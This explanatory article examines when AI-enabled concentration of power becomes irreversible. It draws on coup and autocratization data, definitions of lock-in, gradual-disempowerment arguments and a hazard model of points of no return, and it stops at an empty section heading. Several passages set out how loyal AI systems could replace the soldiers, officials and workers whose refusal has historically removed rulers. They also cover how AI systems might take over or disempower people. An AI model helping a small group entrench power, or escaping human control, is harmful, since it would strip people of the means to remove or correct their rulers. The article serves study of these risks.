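# When AI-enabled concentration of power becomes irreversible, and how long the chance to undo it lasts

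## What is political entrenchment, and how has concentrated power been undone in the past?

Political entrenchment is any change that makes the people who hold power harder to remove or constrain. For example, a government might redraw electoral districts in its own favor, or a general might take over a state and then replace its judges. Voters, courts, soldiers, rivals or crowds have still removed many rulers who tried this. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it could prevent such removals. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of how rulers have kept and lost power.

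Lawyers use the word more broadly. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) define entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. By that definition constitutions entrench rights, and few people object. Levinson and Sachs distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for voting, legislating and amending constitutions, from functional entrenchment, which gets the same result through ordinary policy. In one of their examples, Wisconsin's Republican legislature in 2011 sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which tend to supply Democratic campaigns with money and organizers, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. None of this required changing election law. Levinson and Sachs concede that counting functional entrenchment blurs the line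 between entrenchment and normal politics, since Franklin Roosevelt also designed Social Security so that no later politician could scrap it. Still, anyone who watches only the election rules will miss entrenchment through ordinary policy.

Consolidation is the period after people seize or win power when they remove the remaining checks on themselves. Autocratization is a substantial and sustained decline in a country's democratic institutions and practices. It can happen in democracies and in countries that are already autocratic.

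The main source of data on autocratization is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode of autocratization when yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1 within several years. By that rule, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The threshold is a convention that keeps measurement error from being counted as real change, but it also means a country can become considerably less democratic before it appears on the list.

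### Coups, self-coups and gradual erosion

Political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup, roughly, as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive. Their dataset runs from 1950 to at least August 2026. It treats a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, so a junta that falls in its third week still counts as a success. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 281 never got past conspiracy. Plotters attempted the other 880, and 472 of those, a little over half, succeeded.

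In a self-coup, an incumbent seizes powers that the law denies them. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in 1992 by suspending the constitution and the parliament. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. According to Goldsmith, self-coups differ from other takeovers because they are sudden and illegal and the incumbent takes a direct part. Counts vary a lot with the definition. Researchers writing in Asia Times recorded only 46 since 1945, but they left out every leader who had not been democratically elected. More than half of the attempts in democracies targeted the judiciary or the legislature, and around 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office.

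Gradual erosion needs no such break. An elected government packs a court one year and tightens a media law the next, without ever abolishing elections or closing parliament. Erosion accounts for about 70 percent of the episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1994 and 2017, whereas coups, foreign invasions and self-coups made up nearly all of the earlier ones. People usually cite Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who governed for sixteen years until he lost an election in April 2026. Erosion is harder for opponents to rally against than a coup or self-coup, because it doesn't happen on a single date and most of its steps are lawful or look lawful.

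### Why rulers need other people

Rulers cannot exercise power alone, however they gained it. They can control a population by force only as long as the people who apply that force cooperate. The philosopher David Hume made this point in his eighteenth-century essay "Of the First Principles of Government", writing that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

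The same is true of people outside the palace guard. Soldiers and police supply the coercion, officials turn decisions into permits, arrests and pension payments, and workers and taxpayers supply the money. A ruling coalition of party bosses, generals or business owners protects the ruler from rivals in return for a share of the spoils. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, or can work slowly, and some can join the ruler's opponents. Refusing is dangerous alone and much safer in large numbers, so whether people refuse depends heavily on whether they expect others to join them.

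Svolik (2012) argues that dictators face two conflicts, one with the masses and one with the elites who share power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalize when they have more to fear from a mass revolt than from a coup by elites, and become more autocratic when the coup is the greater threat. If they are right, much of a ruler's consolidation of power is aimed at the ruler's own allies.

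South Korea is a recent example of how much can depend on cooperation. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent special forces to shut down the National Assembly. According to GIGA (2025), a German institute that studies world regions, the troops were slow to deploy, and some soldiers refused orders or stalled on purpose. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his rush to the parliament and called on citizens to defend it. Those who came physically kept soldiers out of the main hall. Inside, 190 lawmakers, including members of Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to lift martial law, and Yoon gave in six hours after the declaration.

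Removing Yoon from office took another four months. Parliament impeached him on December 14, but hundreds of security agents guarded his residence, and investigators did not manage to arrest him until January 15. Meanwhile, the acting president refused to fill three empty seats on the Constitutional Court, which had to rule on the impeachment. The court unanimously upheld the impeachment on April 4, 2025.

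Such attempts cannot be counted on to fail by themselves. Yoon had placed old schoolmates in key posts in the military, the police and the intelligence services, and significant parts of the force obeyed unlawful orders. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

### The routes of removal

A route of removal is a way in which rulers can lose power. Most cases fall under one or more of seven.

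| Route | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | Voters choose someone else, and the ruler has to accept the result. | Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026. |
| Courts and legislatures | Judges or lawmakers use their legal powers to cancel a ruler's acts or end the ruler's term. | South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court confirmed the removal. |
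| Refusal of orders | Soldiers, police or officials decline to carry out an order, or stall until it no longer matters. | In August 1991 Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. |
| Elite splits | Members of the ruling coalition turn on the ruler. | Fellow officers ousted General Roberto Viola, Argentina's military president, in 1981. |
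| Mass protest and strikes | So many people stop obeying or working that the ruler cannot govern. | Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after four weeks of unrest. |
| Outside pressure | Other states use sanctions, threats or troops. | Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept an election defeat in 2016, and went into exile when neighboring countries intervened. |
| Death | The ruler dies, and the successors cannot or will not keep the system going. | Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977. |

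These routes often combine. Mass protests in 2016 pushed South Korea's parliament to impeach an earlier president, Park Geun-hye. Jammeh lost an election, and foreign troops then enforced the result.

The main threat to dictators has been the people around them. Svolik finds that about two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and that regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of that group, or nearly half of all dictators. Popular revolts have since become more important relative to coups. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that revolts brought down 4 percent of ousted autocrats during the Cold War and 12 percent after it. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10 percent in the latest years. Revolts brought down a quarter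 of the dictators who lost power between 2010 and 2012, but that period included the Arab Spring, so the figure is not good evidence of a trend.

Elected leaders who erode democracy are a separate and more hopeful case. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) found that most of them leave office, and that losing an election is not an uncommon way for them to go. On this evidence, Orbán's loss was not a freak event, though it stunned many observers.

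Removing a ruler can leave the concentration of power intact. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset of autocratic breakdowns between 1946 and 2010 that records when whole regimes ended, and they compare it with measures that track only changes of leader. After Viola fell, for example, the military regime carried on for another two years (Wikipedia, *Regime change in autocracies*). Removal by insiders has ended the most dictators' careers, but it is one of the less reliable ways to disperse power because the insiders usually want the ruler's powers for themselves.

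Rulers seldom give up power voluntarily. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines all democratizations since 1800 and concludes that a deliberate choice to share or surrender power may help explain up to about a third of them. Much of the rest resulted from rulers' mistakes. Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile, asked voters in 1988 for eight more years in office, expected to get them, and lost. Past reversals therefore happened partly because rulers had bad information or used bad judgment, and a ruler who made fewer mistakes could well stay in power longer than the historical average.

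### Why AI changes the question

Every route in the table except death depends on people who can hurt the ruler by refusing, defecting, voting or intervening. Advanced AI might change that by letting a few people control systems that do work that used to need the consent of many. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with a passage in which Arendt argued, decades earlier, that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and that only "robot soldiers" could change this. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes a broader version of the argument. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders had to keep them willing to work, but a group with a large enough AI workforce could attempt a project of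 that size without persuading anyone. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and might rebel, and that reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. All of this is a projection, since no ruler has yet used AI to do without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. 80,000 Hours also lists ways in which it might never happen. Competition could put equally good AI in many hands, a leading developer's advantage could fade, and the same technology could make governments more transparent.

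## What does it mean to say that concentrated power can no longer be undone?

When people call a ruler's power irreversible, they may mean that nobody can undo it, or only that nobody is likely to. For example, any dictator could resign tomorrow, but hardly any will. Writers on AI and power define irreversibility differently, and the definition they choose affects how early they would say the chance to act runs out.

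### Definitions in use

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject that wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), because calling a change impossible requires saying for whom it is impossible. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.) Suppose AI systems run the world, and their builders made them dislike certain changes. The systems might be physically able to make those changes but never do so.

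They define lock-in by probability instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, so a less informed person can say that an institution has, for example, an even chance of being very stable. The three admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to a new argument.

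The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that the term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, and so misses the central cases, in which powerful people shape society a certain way and keep doing so even though they could change their minds. He also considers defining lock-in as any state that will very probably persist, but that would exclude a case in which the winner of a contest between the United States and China set the world's course but later changed its form of government dramatically. He thinks the definition by Finnveden and colleagues is the best available, though it has no sharp boundary because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable".

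Lock-in in this sense concerns the very long run, so a thirty-year dictatorship that was always going to collapse would not qualify, even if its control were total. Lock-in also does not have to involve a ruler. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the word for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

Stead and Hobbs give a more political definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It has three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, the group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result is a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The second condition oddly excludes a group that nobody could stop any longer but that had so far left everyone alone, even though the chance to prevent the harm would already have gone. The definition also doesn't set a threshold for "meaningfully", which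 it needs because many rulers let opposition parties contest elections but make sure of winning them.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, writes about takeover by AI systems rather than by people who control them, but his main point applies to both. He argues that the date that matters is when the people working against the danger lose their ability to reduce it, which could be years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a dangerous system is still contained, but other developers are about to build their own and there is no time to convince them of the risk. In another, weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.

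A human equivalent is a general who has quietly put relatives in charge of every armored unit near the capital. The coup may be a year away, but the civilian government may have lost its chance to prevent it when the last relative was appointed. The general's deputy might still be able to stop it, so the date when it becomes too late depends on who is trying to prevent the coup.

Researchers who study loss of control over AI systems have a similar disagreement. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat lost control as irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. They treated the question as a matter of degree and plotted twelve scenarios by severity and persistence, meaning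 how hard the harm is to interrupt. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so political power needs a separate scale.

### Degrees of reversibility

One way to grade political power is by what it would take to remove the people who hold it.

| Degree | What removal takes | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary procedure | An election, court ruling or parliamentary vote that the ruler obeys | Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026. |
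| Extraordinary but peaceful means | Mass protest, a general strike or a negotiated transition | Mass protests in 2016 pushed South Korea's parliament to impeach Park. |
| Elite split, force or foreign action | People with weapons, or with power inside the regime, turn on the ruler | Jammeh left the Gambia when neighboring countries intervened. |
| No foreseeable means | Nothing that informed observers can name | No past case clearly belongs here. |

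The degrees show which means of undoing concentrated power remain, but those means may be unlikely to work. Voters may have the legal power to remove a president who controls every television station, but little hope of doing it. The last degree also depends on how much observers can foresee. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Sceptics reply that no regime has ever been permanent.

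Environmental scientists use the word "irreversible" frequently and often loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles that rely on the idea and found that about three-quarters never define it. One of the better definitions it collected comes from the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who calls a change irreversible if the system does not recover when the original pressure is gone, so that recovery takes a larger push in the other direction. The same thing happens in politics when, for example, a bare majority is enough to put allies on a court but removing them takes a two-thirds majority.

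Two concentrations of power can be irreversible to the same degree and still differ in how much harm undoing them would cause, how long it would take, and how fully they could be undone. For example, a civil war can remove a dictator, but people may reasonably prefer living under the dictator to fighting the war.

Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions of irreversibility based on recovery time, both from glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the older glossary, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did, whereas in the newer one recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a president captures the courts in two years and the next government needs ten to repair them, the capture is irreversible under the older definition, but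 under the newer one the answer depends on whether one cares about the next election or the next generation.

Completeness is how much people have undone. They can remove a ruler without restoring the institutions, and even if they restore those, the harm may remain unrepaired. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If undoing a dictatorship required full repair, every dictatorship that had killed anyone would be irreversible from the first death, and the word "irreversible" would not help distinguish between cases.

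### One country at three dates

Imagine a republic called Velmara, which elects a president, Ilse Maro, for a five-year term.

At the end of year 1, Maro has put allies in charge of the state broadcaster and the tax office. An independent commission still counts the votes. The next parliament could replace both officials by a simple majority, and the harm so far is mostly some lost jobs. Ordinary procedure is enough to remove her and restore the institutions.

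By year 7, Maro has won reelection with two-thirds of the seats in parliament. In year 6 she used that majority to appoint eleven of the fifteen constitutional judges for twelve years each. She also wrote the media and election laws into the constitution, where only another two-thirds majority can change them. Her opponents now have 54 percent in the polls. If they win in year 10, she will leave office, but the judges will stay until year 18 and can strike down her successor's laws until then. They would be holdovers, meaning appointees, laws or institutions of a former regime that survive its defeat and obstruct its successor. Voters can still remove Maro in an ordinary election, but restoring the institutions soon would take an extraordinary step, such as a new constitution that both sides accept.

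Now suppose Maro calls off the year 10 election. By year 15 her opponents are in prison or abroad, and her cousin commands the presidential guard. Voters can no longer remove her, but the guard or a foreign army could, and a stroke could also end her rule. If the guard removes her, the cousin probably takes over and keeps the judges, much as Argentina's military regime carried on after it ousted General Viola. Even a democratic successor could not bring back the prisoners who died, and would struggle to rebuild the old institutions because many of the judges, editors and election officials who knew how to run them have emigrated or retired.

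### Does a lack of political will count?

When AI earns so much money that nobody will slow it down, as in Kokotajlo's example, governments still have the legal power to act and lack only the will. Some people treat this as a point of no return, because a society might depend on its AI systems so heavily that it would never choose to switch them off, even though it could. But people who don't care this year may care a great deal after a recession or a massacre, and it seems wrong to call something a point of no return if a change of mood could reverse it.

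The objection holds for temporary apathy. Suppose that each year there is a random one in ten chance that people are willing to resist a ruler. The chance that they are unwilling for twenty years in a row is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so one quiet year is weak evidence that they have given up for good. Fear and resignation tend to last from one year to the next, so the real chance of twenty quiet years would be higher.

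But the will to undo concentrated power can also return too late. In year 12 the people of Velmara might be furious, but the election commission, unions and newspapers they could have used in year 4 might no longer exist. A ruler might also prevent that will from returning. MacAskill describes a possible dictatorship after AGI in which the population has been designed to support the leader, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Nothing like that exists yet. Censorship and the exile of dissidents are older and much less reliable ways to get part of the same effect.

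A lack of will therefore makes concentrated power irreversible only if something keeps the will from returning, or if the means of reversal will be gone by the time it does. It helps to estimate separately how likely a reversal is to succeed if certain people try, and how likely they are to try. A foreign government considering sanctions mainly needs the first estimate, since it decides for itself whether to act. A lone dissident needs both, because one person cannot make everyone else willing to act and has to take their willingness as given.

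### Putting a date on it

Some critics doubt that there is an objective point of no return. Whether it is too late to stop something depends on the means available to stop it, so they think the date of any such point depends on whose plans are being considered.

Climate scientists calculate points of no return even though the dates depend on human choices. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) gives the latest year the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees Celsius in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by 2 percentage points a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5 points a year. Requiring a 95 percent chance changed the 2035 date to 2022. The dates differ because of the policy or the tolerance for risk that people chose, since the physics is the same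 in all three cases.

Aengenheyster and colleagues used dozens of climate simulations to build their model of the point of no return for climate action, and found that its dates were uncertain by a few years at most. Nobody has a comparable model of political entrenchment. An estimate for a country has to rest on expert judgment and on past cases that are only roughly similar, so it could easily be wrong by much more. MacAskill writes that rulers who keep using one secure period to prepare a longer one might pass the point of no return before the technology for permanent rule exists.

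Hindsight doesn't settle the matter either. Orbán's defeat proves that voters could still remove him, but someone who gave them a 10 percent chance in 2022 was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten. One can only score such forecasts by looking at many of them together.

Still, the climate work shows what a usable definition has to contain. The point of no return is the time after which the chance of ever undoing a concentration of power stays below a stated level, and the window runs from when power is concentrated until that point. Applying this definition requires replacing "ever" with a number of years and specifying who would try to undo the concentration. Let P(t) be the probability that those people, if they start trying at time t, succeed within T years. The point of no return is then the first date from which P(t) stays below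 the chosen level p.

The choice of T can matter as much as the choice of p. Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in 1975. In 1940, someone could reasonably have called his rule irreversible over the next ten years, but not over the next fifty. According to Buhr and colleagues, two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A dictatorship that outlasts everyone now alive would count as permanent over some political horizons, even if it lasted for only a small part of the ethical one.

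When we ask who could undo a concentration of power, we have to exclude the ruler. Otherwise every dictatorship would be reversible, since the dictator can resign at any time. Even with Maro excluded, Velmara's point of no return comes at different times for different people. If p is 10 percent and T is ten years, the voters probably pass theirs soon after she cancels the election. The commander of the guard may never pass his, but he has little reason to bring the elections back.

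## Does the chance to undo it end suddenly or shrink step by step?

Maro's opponents in the imaginary Velmara lost their options over fifteen years. A ruler with a fully automated army might eliminate most such options in a week. If the chance to undo a concentration of power shrinks a little each year, a late response takes more effort than an early one but can still work. But a response even a day late may be worthless if the chance ends on a particular day, and there may be little warning, because the ruler can look as removable as ever until then.

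### One event that closes several routes

The argument for a sudden end is that five of the seven routes (elections, courts, refusal, elite splits and mass protest) depend on the ruler needing other people's cooperation. Officials and police have to carry out court rulings, for example, and generals who turn on a ruler need troops who will follow them. A ruler who stopped needing those people would weaken all five routes at once.

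*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a coup backed by AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and manual workers, and that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. Soldiers who have lost their jobs to machines can't mutiny, and a strike does little damage if machines can take over the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who helped with the coup, leaving no inner circle to split. The ruler wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that totally loyal police drones and robots could help a ruler keep power by suppressing uprisings.

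All of this is projection, and even if it is right, the change may be less sudden than it sounds. Armies take years to buy and deploy new weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think military competition could rush the decision. The decisive event might then be the last step of a process that many people had watched. Foreign intervention and the ruler's death also don't depend on anyone's consent at home. Davidson and colleagues accept that other states could stop the rulers of a single country from locking in their control.

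### Losses that add up

The best-known account of a slow loss is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025. They argue that people could lose influence over society without anyone seizing power, because AI systems gradually take over the work that gave people that influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the steps. AI replaces workers and then economic decision-makers, AI-generated content changes the culture, and the state comes to rely on an AI bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no way to take part. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. For example, people with less economic power have less say over policy, including the policies that might have protected their jobs.

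Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity losing influence to AI systems, but the same process could also benefit a few people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Most people are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. In this scenario, democracy ends without a clear date.

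*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if influence is low and realistic means of restoring it have gone for good. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for this, past which restoring human capacity no longer makes sense for an institution. If a tax ministry hands its audits to AI, it could still rehire its inspectors two years later. After twenty years, they would have retired, nobody would have trained new ones, and rebuilding the profession would cost far more than continuing to use the machines. Nobody has yet measured such a threshold, but it arrives sooner if AI improves quickly or the ministry delegates more deeply.

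Jedlička's main objection is that such stories include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organize, and he expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious conflict. The change could then reverse or become abrupt. He is right that it would be historically unusual for a society to gradually lose its power without a fight. But either side could win, and rulers who win such fights often have fewer rivals afterward.

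An older ratchet theory comes from the economist Robert Higgs, who summarizes it in an article for Econlib. He argues that governments take on extraordinary powers in wars and depressions and later give up most of them, but not all. The rest survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and people get used to a more active state. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of GDP in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920, and was 30 percent in 1937. One paper in a set introduced by Hall (2025) extends the ratchet to crises that pile up on one another, and the arrival of advanced AI might be a period of such crises. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects new dangers, such as widely accessible bioweapons, to give governments a good reason to build surveillance systems that would also protect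 those governments from their opponents.

Crises may matter less than Higgs thinks. A writer for Econlib (2014) gave up the theory after reading the economist Tyler Cowen, who pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's own figures show Swedish spending climbing from 31 percent of GDP in 1960 to 60.1 percent in 1980, in peacetime. A more basic problem with applying the ratchet to entrenchment is that a state can grow enormously while an ordinary election is still enough to remove its leaders. British voters went on replacing their governments throughout the twentieth century, and in 1976 Swedish voters removed the Social Democrats, who had led the government almost without a break since 1932. The ratchet makes removal harder only when it leaves rulers with powers they can use against opponents, such as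 surveillance or detention without trial.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains why small advantages can grow without any crisis. In a "path dependent" process, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching becomes harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. Red ends up in the majority 75 percent of the time if the first ball drawn is red, and 94 percent of the time if the first three are. Adding one extra black ball after the first red draw restores even odds, but adding it after a thousand draws changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same intervention has less effect as the draws accumulate, though no single draw rules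 out the alternative.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this, because people in authority can rewrite the rules that decide who gets authority next. For example, a party with a slim majority can redraw districts and win a larger majority. He adds that growing inequality of power can make conflict less visible, since people who expect to lose stop fighting.

### Lock-in escape velocity

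MacAskill (2025) argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a ruler could turn a short period of security into permanent rule. He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The leaders also don't need a grand plan, since they might at first only want to stay in office and begin to lock in particular laws or values later.

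Even if each period is twice as long as the last, leaders who run the same risk in every period will almost certainly lose power eventually. Suppose "very likely" means 90 percent each time. The leaders then have a 73 percent chance of lasting through the first three periods, which total 70 years, and a 48 percent chance of lasting through seven, which total 1,270 years. If they also halve the risk each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, their chance of ruling forever is about 81 percent. Permanent rule therefore depends on whether a secure ruler can keep making the next, longer period safer than the last.

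Jacob Watts, a reader of the post, noticed that it also assumes the leaders' motives stay the same. Rulers and their heirs sometimes change their minds, and some past democratizations may have happened because rulers chose to give up power. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a partial answer, which is that holding on to power helps people protect whatever they value, and giving it up risks handing it to someone worse. Many dictators have used this reasoning, and it would appeal to well-meaning rulers too.

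### A model with a falling removal hazard

A little mathematics makes it easier to compare the sudden and gradual cases. The removal hazard is the chance per year that a ruler or regime loses power, given that it has lasted so far. The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real country. Let the hazard at time t be

h(t) = h0·e^(−kt)

where h0 is the hazard at the start and k is the speed at which it falls. Added up over all future time, the hazard comes to h0/k, and the chance that nobody ever removes the ruler is exp(−h0/k). For a ruler who is still in power at time t, the chance that someone will eventually succeed is 1 − exp(−h(t)/k). The table starts every case at 10 percent a year and puts the point of no return at the moment when that remaining chance drops below 5 percent.

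| Path of the hazard | Chance that nobody ever removes the ruler | Point of no return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 10% a year | Zero (the chance of lasting even 50 years is below 1%) | Never |
| Halves every five years | About 49% | After about 19 years |
| Halves every year | About 87% | After about 1.5 years |
| Stays at 10% for eight years, then drops to zero | About 45% | After about 7.5 years |

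Faster consolidation shortens the window more than proportionally. If a ruler consolidates five times as fast, so that the hazard of removal halves every year instead of every five, the window shrinks to about a thirteenth of its length. If the hazard halved every four months, the chance of ever removing the ruler would be below 5 percent from the first day, so there would be no window.

The rulers in the second and fourth rows have a similar chance of lasting forever, but they would look very different in year 7. The gradual consolidator's risk of losing power has fallen to about 4 percent a year, while the other ruler's is still 10 percent, so an observer who judged by current risk would worry more about the gradual consolidator. Yet the gradual consolidator still has a 24 percent chance of eventually losing power, compared with under 10 percent for the other ruler, whose risk disappears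 after one more year. When the chance to remove a ruler ends suddenly, opponents can infer little from the ruler's current weakness about how much time they have left.

The last row assumes that the event closes every route to removing the ruler. If foreign intervention and the ruler's death still left a 1.5 percent chance of removal each year, the chance over the next 50 years would be 53 percent. For that to drop to 5 percent, the yearly chance would have to fall to 0.1 percent. An automated army alone probably wouldn't reduce it that far.

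### How slow changes cause sudden ones

A slow cause can have an abrupt effect, so the contrast between sudden and gradual is partly misleading. Kuran (1989) uses this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately expected the Shah to put down the unrest.

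Kuran's explanation is that people hide their opinions. In his model, everyone publicly backs either the government or the opposition, weighing the rewards of joining the larger camp against the discomfort of lying about what they think. In one example, the opposition collapses if people expect it to have less than half of the support, and grows to 80 percent if they expect more. If the opposition then gets better at rewarding its supporters, the tipping point falls from 50 to 20 percent. Public opposition is zero before and after this change, so nobody can see that the government has become much easier to topple. A small event that convinces people that a fifth of the country is against the government would now be enough to bring everyone over to the opposition.

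This theory explains how rulers fall, but the same mechanism can also protect them. Suppose a palace guard has 100 officers. The first would refuse an unlawful order alone, the second would refuse if one other officer had, the third if two had, and so on. The first refusal then leads all 100 to refuse. If the ruler replaces the fifth officer with a loyalist or a machine, only four refuse, because the sixth would need to see five refusals first. By replacing one percent of the guard, the ruler has nearly eliminated one way of being removed. In a real guard, many officers would need to see the same number of refusals before joining, so the ruler would have to replace more of them. The mutiny could still go from likely to hopeless within a few appointments.

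Such models are hard to test because they can explain almost any surprise after it happens. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned Kuran's theory into computer simulations to study which conditions make these rare cascades more or less likely. Kuran expects revolutions to look inevitable in hindsight, when people no longer hide their grievances.

Calm in a country is also hard to interpret, because Kuran and Pierson offer different explanations for it. People may be quiet because they have correctly concluded that they can't win, as in Pierson's account, or because each of them wrongly believes that the others are content, as in Kuran's. A ruler could be close to permanent security in the first case and close to falling in the second, but street protests and opinion polls might look the same in both.

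### Telling the two patterns apart

If the chance of removal shrinks step by step, late reversals should take longer and be harder than early ones, and different routes to removal should weaken at different times. If it ends suddenly, removals should stay about as common as before until some event, such as a purge of the officer corps, after which several routes fail together. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like those used to forecast time series might detect a gradual loss of control. It also warns that people might notice such a loss only after they had ceded their authority. Because these methods are designed to detect gradual change, they would work badly if the chance of removal fell without warning.

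Records of past rulers can make it look as if rulers become more secure with time even when none of them do. Suppose half of all rulers have a constant 20 percent chance of losing power each year and the other half have a constant 2 percent chance. The average risk starts at 11 percent, but after ten years most of the weaker rulers are gone and the average among the survivors is below 5 percent, although no ruler has consolidated power. To show that rulers entrench themselves step by step, researchers have to follow the same rulers over time and see whether particular steps, such as capturing a court, lowered their risk of losing power.

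The model's most serious flaw is that its hazard never rises again. Real rulers lose wars, grow old, run out of money and quarrel with their heirs, and their opponents learn from earlier failures. If these pressures kept the hazard at or above half a percent a year, even a very secure regime would have a 39 percent chance of falling within a century, and the chance of permanent rule would be zero in every row of the table.

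MacAskill doubts that the shocks will continue. In the Forethought essay, he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. Rulers have lost power because they died, made mistakes, faced foreign rivals or failed to foresee a new technology, and he argues that sufficiently advanced technology could remove each of these causes. That would take extreme longevity or digital copies of rulers, far better forecasting, and either a single world power or defenses that no rival could break. Until a ruler had these protections, the old shocks could still raise the chance of losing power, so in his account that chance is highest in the early secure periods.

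## How fast have past rulers consolidated power after taking it?

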